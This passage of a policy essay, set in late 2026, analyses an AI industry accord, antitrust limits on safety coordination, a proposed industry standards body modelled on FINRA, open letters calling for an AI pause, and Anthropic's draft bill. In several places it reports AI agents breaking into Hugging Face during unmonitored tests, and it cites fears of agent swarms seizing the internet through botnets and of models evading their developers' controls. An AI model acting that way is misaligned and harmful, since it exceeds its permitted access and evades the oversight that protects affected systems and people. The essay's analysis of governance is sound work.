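The four layers are sensible, but they add little at a company that already has most of them. OpenAI had an internal safety panel and a board safety committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face during unmonitored tests. An external audit might have caught the lack of monitoring if the auditor had been free to ask which tests ran without it. None of the reported commitments specifies how much an auditor may see, whether the public can read the findings, or how much risk would require a company to stop.

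### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's coverage. Because the accord is only morally binding, nobody can take a company to court just for breaking it. Trump signed it too, but a president's signature does not turn an agreement with companies into a law. He also said it was "almost like a constitution", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026), but courts can enforce a constitution against people who would prefer to ignore it.

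A company that broke its word might still suffer for it, but only if someone outside the company found out. Customers and employees could then object, and the administration could retaliate, as it had against Anthropic earlier in the year.

Regulators also have an indirect legal route, because the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers. It has often done so when a business broke its published privacy policy. If a developer advertised that independent auditors had checked a model when none had, the FTC or a state attorney general could probably bring a similar case. Such a case works best against a specific false statement, and would be much harder to win against a company that commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

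### Antitrust law and an agreement to slow down

Austin reports that the frontier developers called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds, such as bare agreements to fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal. If three AI companies agreed to release nothing for three months, a court might well see that as an agreement to limit output.

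The companies would answer that they were trying to prevent a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress.

The penalties include up to ten years in prison for executives in a criminal case, and customers can sue for three times what they lost. If a joint pause cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe them $3 billion. Such a lawsuit could easily fail because customers would struggle to prove what an unreleased model would have been worth to them, but a company's lawyers would still worry about it.

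Antitrust law does not explain every failure to slow down. A company that pauses by itself, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, has made no agreement with anyone. Rivals may also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, because antitrust law does not generally punish lobbying. It does discourage rivals from promising each other to pause when no public authority requires it.

Austin thinks the accord looks like a "soft antitrust waiver", because it gives federal approval to the companies' regular meetings. It is a weak waiver, because although the president can tell federal officials not to sue, a later president can reverse that, and customers and state attorneys general can sue without the president's approval. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had run a scheme to support petrol prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known about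 the scheme and encouraged it, but the court reasoned that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised.

Meetings about how to test a model carry much less legal risk, since courts usually weigh the benefits of a safety standard. The accord therefore reassures the companies most about things they could probably have done anyway. An actual slowdown remains risky, especially after Trump's threat. Austin argues that this suits the administration, which can approve the coordination it likes and still use antitrust enforcement against the rest.

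Congress could solve the problem by exempting specific safety agreements. A good exemption would be narrow. It might let companies agree on when a dangerous model needs more testing, but not on prices or wages. It could also require a public official to approve each agreement, which would make it harder for companies to disguise a cartel as a safety measure.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

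On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

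SAFA would have four main jobs, by 李's account:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

OpenAI blamed its slow disclosures on the lack of a reporting standard, which the incident rules could supply. The rules would also let outsiders compare companies if all the companies counted incidents the same way and published the results.

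The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted it had the resources to keep up. CAISI could examine more models if SAFA supplied extra testers, but if SAFA replaced it, the government would depend on the industry to assess the dangers of its own products.

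The candidates for SAFA's senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, 金融界 reports. He had left his job as a White House AI adviser only in June. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The companies had not yet contacted some of the people under consideration. The candidates are knowledgeable, and METR has published uncomfortable findings about OpenAI. But Christiano would be advising a body that sets standards for OpenAI while helping to govern OpenAI's parent.

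Neither Chinese report names a source of funding. The three founding companies are the obvious candidates, and a body that relied on them for its budget might hesitate to fail one of their models. A fee fixed several years in advance would help, because a member could not cut it after a bad result.

SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need assessment. The founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, in the first round. Those developers might later have to meet standards that their competitors had written. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, as a government regulator can when established companies capture it.

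### How FINRA works and what SAFA would lack

SAFA's founders modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. FINRA has existed under that name since 2007, but its system dates from a 1938 law that let an association of brokers regulate its own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

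| Question | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, for most firms that deal in securities with the public | No law requires it |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC approves most rule changes, usually after public comment | No public body |
| What happens to a company that breaks them? | FINRA can fine it, suspend it or expel it from the business | The founders had not announced any penalties |
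| Where can that company appeal? | To the SEC, and then to a federal court | No public body has the job of hearing appeals |
| Who can discipline the organisation itself? | The SEC | No public body |

A brokerage firm that FINRA expels generally cannot keep selling securities to the public, but an AI company that left SAFA could release a new model the next day. SAFA could get some power from contracts in which members agree in advance to pay fines or to let it publish their failures. A court would probably enforce such a contract. But the contracts would bind only the companies that signed them, and the most reckless developer has the strongest reason to refuse.

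The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why an overseer matters. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The association was supposed to police those dealers, who had great influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its rules and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. If SAFA went easy on its founders in the same way, no agency would have the job of correcting it.

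An overseer can also protect a small company from its larger rivals. In the 1970s, an official at the leading maker of a boiler safety device used his position on an engineering society's committee to help produce a letter casting doubt on a competitor's device. The leading company's salespeople then showed the letter to customers. The competitor sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1982, but by then its business had failed. A start-up whose model SAFA judged unsafe would likewise need a faster way to appeal than going to court.

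The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud for years despite repeated warnings. But the president appoints its commissioners, the Senate confirms them and Congress can change its powers, whereas SAFA's founders answer to their boards and shareholders.

Congress could fill the gap by giving CAISI or another agency the SEC's role. In July, when a joint body still seemed likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on its design. SAFA's founders have since had to give up the feature that makes FINRA more than a trade association.

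### The case for a private body, and Austin's objection

The best argument for SAFA is that it could exist soon. Its founders could adopt a testing standard in weeks and revise it when a new kind of model appeared, without waiting for Congress. They also employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed Hassabis's proposal, saying third-party tests could produce standards "to feed into policy". Bankers had likewise organised themselves to write codes of conduct before Congress passed the 1938 law that created FINRA's system.

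But private bodies can be slow. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and industry standards, and three years later Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still thought they needed something stronger. A person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to people's fears by creating new institutions without solving the underlying problem. A new body could also delay a law if legislators decided that the industry was already dealing with the issue.

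Austin objects that neither SAFA nor the accord is representative, transparent or accountable. The accord is clearly unrepresentative, because executives and officials negotiated it with no role for Congress or for the people who bear the risks. SAFA could be somewhat more representative if it gave most of its board seats to people from outside the industry, but its founders would still choose those people unless someone else appointed them.

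Secrecy would be easier to fix. The companies could publish SAFA's standards, test results and meeting minutes, leaving out details that would help attackers. The government has also kept confidential the voluntary framework under which officials review frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. If it stays confidential, outsiders can't check whether officials treat every developer alike.

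Accountability is the hardest of the three to add later, because it requires someone who can overrule the companies. Austin concludes that SAFA is no more democratic than the government behaviour it responds to. That seems too harsh, since SAFA has no power to prosecute anyone and its founders would mainly be restricting themselves. An undemocratic body that makes models safer would still be worth having. The objection becomes much stronger if officials treat SAFA as a reason not to legislate. At the signing ceremony, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

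### Results by December

VandeHei and Allen wrote on December 2 that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" since Amodei's essay in September. The accord contains no means of enforcement, so it could hardly have produced any in nine weeks. It is fairer to judge the accord by whether the companies changed how they work. OpenAI began its first embedded assessments in November, which fits the promise of external audits, but it had its own reasons to begin them after the Hugging Face break-in. SAFA had not publicly launched by early December, but its planned launch date had not yet passed.

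Some of the companies that signed the accord were already asking for more. On November 30, Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and OpenAI's leaders separately argued for shared limits the same day. These requests suggest that they did not think the accord had settled the matter.

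## Open letters and petitions: do calls for regulation say what they want?

The executives who asked for binding rules in November 2026 joined a campaign that scientists, activists and AI workers had been running since 2023. Much of that campaign consisted of short open letters with many signatures. Many critics think these letters frighten people without telling legislators what to do.

### Alarm without specifics

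An open letter that warns about AI without proposing a specific rule could be worse than useless, because it would leave the drafting of the law to the companies it should restrain. A senator might read that AI could kill everyone, believe it, and want to act, but find no rule in the letter that she could vote on. Her committee might then hold hearings on extinction instead of on chatbots that harm children or software that wrongly rejects job applicants. The letter would also scare voters and advertise a few companies by telling the public that their products are powerful enough to end the world. When the committee finally drafted a bill, it would need help with the details, and the companies have the most experts and lawyers.

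People in the US government have made parts of this argument. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026 the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", and several executives called for a slowdown. Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them" and that it reminded him of a Trojan horse (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026). He also told Americans that they "should not be scared" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). In October he compared the uproar over AI and the attempts to regulate it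 to the authorities' response to Covid-19 (Vedomosti, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026, in Russian).

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar complaint in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, saying he was surprised that many people developing AI spoke in a way "so filled with doom". Among journalists, Albergotti (2026) worries in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls that September's public conversation "absurd and irresponsible".

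TechRadar's September 16 opinion piece *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that no executive who endorsed a slowdown had named a model that would be delayed. That was a fair criticism at the time. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra twelve days later because the model had failed safety tests, but the company had made no agreement with its rivals to slow down.

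Some critics are no more specific. Asked about the calls for a pause, Vance said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and that Congress and the White House should agree on an approach, neither of which is a proposal a legislator could vote on.

The backlash may also have had organised support. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the idea that safety warnings are a paid influence campaign. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are also working to publicise AI risk. Since both sides have money behind them, readers will learn more from the letters themselves than from guessing at motives.

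### Five questions for a proposed rule

A rule that a legislature could pass has to specify who it covers, when it applies, what it requires, who enforces it and what the penalty is. A speed limit, for example, covers drivers, applies whenever they use a certain road and requires them to stay below a certain speed. The police enforce it, and the penalty is a fine.

The earliest of the four well-known texts about AI considered here is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder, the early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to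 be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

The signatories also wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They listed seven things governments should provide at a minimum, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter also makes an early case for public control. Its signatories asked whether society should risk losing control of civilisation, and answered that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

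The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a much shorter text, a single sentence of 22 words, on May 30, 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

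The Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, on October 22, 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. A Center for AI Safety newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the total later passed 134,000.

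Workers at AI companies published the most recent text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list that day, counted 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224.

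| Question | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | All AI labs | Nobody in particular | Anyone developing superintelligence | The US government, but no company |
| What triggers the duty? | Training a system "more powerful than GPT-4" | No trigger | Developing superintelligence, which the statement itself does not define | No trigger |
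| What must they do? | Stop for at least six months and write shared safety protocols | Treat the risk as a global priority | Refrain until both conditions hold | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| Who enforces it? | Governments, if the labs don't stop | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What is the penalty? | None for breaking the pause | No answer | No answer | No answer |

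The pause letter does best, answering four of the questions at least roughly. Its weakest answer is on the trigger, because nobody had defined how to measure whether one model was more powerful than another. A lab could have trained a model that was better than GPT-4 at programming and worse at everything else, and argued that the pause did not apply. Altman soon complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". On April 12, 2023, the institute filled in some of the missing details in a separate paper of policy recommendations.

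The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, gives a legislator almost nothing to vote on, but its organisers did not present it as a bill. It explains that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short sentence could "open up discussion". It was also meant to show experts how many of their colleagues shared their worries, and neither purpose required it to specify when a rule would apply or what the penalty would be.

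The superintelligence statement specifies what developers should not do but leaves open how the prohibition would end. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". That helps, but a law would still have to specify which tasks count and who would run the comparison before anyone had built the system. The two conditions for ending the prohibition, scientific consensus and public buy-in, are even harder to define. Someone would have to decide whether 70 percent of scientists make a consensus, and whether an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament counts as public buy-in.

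Russell, who also signed this statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, but the text uses the word "prohibition". Both readings may be reasonable, since an unapproved drug is prohibited in much the same way, but they could lead to very different laws. On Russell's reading, a company would submit evidence and wait for an answer, while under a prohibition it could not begin until most of the world's experts agreed. Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan earlier in 2025, criticised the statement as too vague to turn into policy.

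In July 2026 Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that "we need a plan for *how* we will do it". Unlike the other texts, the petition asks a named government to prepare for a decision without saying what that decision should be. An official could act on that request, for instance by funding research into how to verify that a data centre in another country has stopped training a model. But the petition imposes no duty on any AI company, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

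The complaint best fits the extinction statement, which is both frightening and unspecific, and partly fits the superintelligence statement. The pause letter is alarming, with its talk of minds that might "replace us", but it is the most specific of the four. The petition leaves out most of what a law needs, but it is also mild and never mentions extinction.

### Why the petition was vague

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the petition *Pacing the Frontier* in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and thinks it was deliberately vague. He argues that the more explicit a letter is, the fewer people will sign it, and that this one struck the best available balance. People could sign it whether they feared extinction or just wanted more time for security work, and whether they wanted to slow down soon or never.

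Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, went through the petition clause by clause. He objected that "address emerging risks" could mean either dealing with today's escaped AI agents or preventing AI from replacing humanity. He also disliked the opening claim that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it might bring.

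Soares is right that the wording hides disagreement. One OpenAI signatory, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another, who posts as @viemccoy, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". A senator reading the petition could not tell how many of the 1,224 signatories supported a power to halt training.

The famous names also make the signatures look more representative than they are. According to Mowshowitz, Andrew Trask compared the list with the number of employees on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. This doesn't show that 96 percent of AI workers opposed the petition. Many may have agreed but never seen it, or worried about their careers, which is why a petition is a poor substitute for a survey. The list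 is still impressive evidence of what well-informed people believe, because several signatories run research at companies that would lose money in a slowdown.

### What was the extra time for?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now supports pacing but thinks that pausing in 2023 "made little sense". He recalls that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares using them to study the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

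This is a stronger criticism than the complaint about missing penalties, which a legislature could fix by adding them to a bill, because no law can make a pause useful if there is nothing to do during it. If Amodei is right, a six-month halt in 2023 might have used up political support that would have done more good three years later.

The pause letter's signatories wanted time to write safety protocols and build institutions, as well as to do laboratory research. The best time for a regulator to hire inspectors and practise tracking computing power is probably while the models are still too weak to be dangerous. Amodei makes a similar argument in his own essay, writing that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", which was as true in 2023 as in 2026. Six months would have been too short to set up a new agency in most countries, but an early start would have left less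 to do in the rush of 2026.

He also has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023 and was far behind OpenAI, so a pause on training anything better than GPT-4 would have held it back. His argument could still be right, and researchers who don't run an AI company could judge how much safety work was possible on the models of the time.

### Existing laws and untrustworthy messengers

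Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, calls "mass panic" the most hostile setting for sound public policy. Wimbish and Dayen ask in the subtitle why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws". They suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a slowdown because the companies were burning through money, and they describe the companies' planned standards body as a step towards a cartel.

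Prosecutors can use existing laws at once, courts already know how to interpret them, and no AI company gets to help draft them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws. They easily pass the five-question test when a company has lied to its customers or damaged someone's property.

Existing laws are a good answer to fraud and to many present harms, but they do much worse on the decisions that the open letters are about, where a danger has to be stopped in advance. No general consumer law specifies which test results should stop a company from training its next model. The nuisance claim against OpenAI came four months after the break-in, and the export law that the federal government used against Anthropic was poorly suited to a jailbreak.

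The financial motive is plausible because a company that spends heavily on training would save money if all its rivals agreed to spend less. Outsiders can't easily check whether that is the real motive. But a rule's merit depends on its effects rather than its sponsor's motives, so a rule that makes the public safer is worth having even if it also increases a company's profits.

In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, the digital rights group's director, wrote that the public can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe its leaders when they describe their technology as dangerous. Greer wants Congress to listen to independent experts and to the communities that AI affects most, and to avoid rules that undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

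That is a sensible way to treat a warning from someone with something to sell. A tobacco executive's admission that cigarettes cause cancer would deserve much more weight than a claim that they are safe, because the admission goes against the executive's interest. The comparison is imperfect, since claiming that a product is dangerously powerful can also attract investors. The distrust is well founded, and Greer's advice about whom to consult would make regulatory capture harder, but "strict regulation that protects people" leaves most of the five questions open.

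### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

The argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms dates back at least to the pause letter. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues wrote the first paper in the letter's references, but within days they rejected the letter, arguing that hypothetical risks were distracting people from the harm that companies were already doing. They asked for a law requiring companies to document and disclose their training data, a more specific request than much of what the letter asked for.

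In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments that tested the claim that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. The 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern.

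In these experiments, warnings alarmed people but did not displace their other worries. This counts against the version of the argument in which readers who believe the extinction warnings stop noticing anything else. But a headline in a survey is much weaker exposure than the weeks of frightening news in September 2026, and the time committees have for hearings is more limited than people's capacity for concern.

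There is less evidence about legislatures. One encouraging case is California, which enacted a law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within about two weeks in autumn 2025. The Federal Trade Commission also opened its inquiry into consumer harm around the time fear of extinction peaked. Neither case proves that nothing was crowded out, because nobody knows what these bodies would have done if there had been less alarm.

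Poll results published alongside the letters can't show whether the letters frightened people. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they thought AI threatened humanity's future, but that poll was taken before the statement came out, so the statement could not have caused the result. Even a warning that did frighten people might be a good one. The objection that it frightens people is strong only if the danger isn't real or nobody can find a way to avoid it.

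### Does a legislature fill in the details?

Defenders of open letters answer the five questions by saying that a petition puts a problem on the agenda and elected representatives then write the rule. Few of the people who marched for clean air could have drafted an emissions standard. This division of labour is also more democratic than having a letter's signatories write the law, but it only works if a legislature acts.

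After the pause letter, no major lab announced a six-month pause, and Musk, who had signed it, incorporated xAI the same month. But in April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they shared the letter's core message, though they disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI and called for an international summit. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times what outsiders estimated GPT-4 had used. The letter had not included a measurable threshold like this. The order did not require a pause, however, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

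The extinction statement probably did what its organisers wanted. Within days, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at the issue carefully. In November 2023 he hosted a summit where more than 25 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration put no duty on any company. ChatGPT had already made AI a major political subject, so some of this response would have happened without the statement.

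The superintelligence statement has had less effect on the law, and Congress has not passed the prohibition it called for. Researchers have since worked out in detail how such a prohibition could operate, so the idea is clear enough to develop. OpenAI's leaders also came closer to it on November 30, 2026, when they proposed that labs should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, though they did not make public support a condition.

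*Pacing the Frontier* led to draft rules fastest. On August 5, eight days after the petition appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a list of possible domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. They first had to define "pacing", and settled on controlling when AI above a specified level of capability may be developed in a given jurisdiction. They also departed from the petition by starting with American rules, which they hoped to extend to other countries later. The petition had therefore left out details that outsiders could supply in about a week, although they called their ideas tentative and had no power to enact them.

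State lawmakers responded on September 4. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they considered the three strongest state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. About five weeks earlier, AI workers had asked the government to build the tools for slowing down. The lawmakers had a reasonable excuse for turning to the companies, since a state cannot negotiate with China or waive federal antitrust law. But their request returned the drafting to the companies, which is the opposite of what the defenders of petitions promise.

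Companies and independent researchers, rather than Congress, did most of the drafting that followed. By the end of November, Amodei had published a plan that included outside audits and would let the government block training. On the same day, Hassabis endorsed a global pact based on a single principle, that humans must always control AI. That pact would fail the five-question test about as badly as the extinction statement does.

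According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks called Amodei's more detailed plan obvious regulatory capture because large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance and businesses with many small custom models could not. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks could make his objection only because the plan was specific enough for someone to work out who would pay for it.

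## Rules proposed by the developers: the pacing plans and Anthropic's draft bill

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed their own rules. In September, Amodei published a plan for slowing down. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. On November 30, both companies published further plans. These texts answer more of the five questions about a proposed rule than most of the open letters do. They are also detailed enough for readers to work out what the companies would gain from the rules.

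### Amodei's September plan

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of this, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control it.

The other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This warning is as alarming as anything in the open letters, but it gives a timeframe and a mechanism, so security experts can debate whether it is realistic. It is still hard to disprove, because a year without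 such an attack would show only that no swarm had tried one.

His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

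The most specific step concerns evaluators, who would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Access to training matters because the first warning signs at OpenAI appeared during training. METR's investigators arrived only after the break-in, but someone with an employee's access could have asked earlier why the company's monitor was off during its cybersecurity tests.

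Anthropic immediately committed to this step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also called on governments to require Anthropic's competitors to do the same. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. However, US bank examiners are government employees with a legal right of access, and their agencies can order a bank to change what it does, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. Even legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed. The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time.

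Amodei says much less about coordination. He gives no number for how fast is too fast, and he notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In September he described coordination as something companies would do with that support. By November he was summarising it as governments and industry working together to "govern the pace of AI". The later wording gives elected governments a bigger role, but he doesn't say in either version who would prevail if governments and companies disagreed.

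The plan is still open to the obvious objection that the people setting the pace would also be selling the product. Amodei replies that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that slower progress would give it time to deliberate. But a say in how AI is used is narrower than a say in how fast companies develop it. Meeting the objection would require giving a legislature the power to set a slower pace than the companies wanted.

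The international step is the least developed. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while still restricting its access to advanced chips. China could reasonably see this as an attempt to keep it behind. But the two policies can coexist, as they did when the United States negotiated nuclear weapons limits with the Soviet Union while joining its allies in restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Amodei also welcomed a smaller step, a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

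### What the draft bill contains

Anthropic had been working on legislation for months before the September essay. In June it published a framework for regulating advanced AI, shortly after OpenAI published its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two. The outside evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block a release. Anthropic's framework, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed.

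The draft bill was meant to turn this framework into law. Politico reported on the confidential text on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main provisions. The bill would apply to frontier developers and their models. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

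A developer could pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company could still hire someone else the following year. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for their ratings and could switch to a more generous agency.

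Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft also has no licensing requirement or quality standard for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would therefore compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Congress could prevent this by having the Commerce Department assign each developer an evaluator, which the developer would still pay for.

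Members of Congress had already considered a stricter bipartisan draft in June (Roll Call, 2026). It would have made large developers hire a verification organisation licensed through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and undergo checks twice a year. A developer that broke the safety requirements could be liable for up to $1 million a day. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, which House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. However, he thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

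### How the blocking clause would work

The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Suppose evaluators find that a new model could help criminals attack the control systems of water utilities, and they expect such an attack to cause about $2 billion in damage. But the criminals would first need other tools, which the evaluators think will take them about a year to build.

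| Condition | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|
| The risk comes from one of the three listed sources | Yes, a cyberattack |
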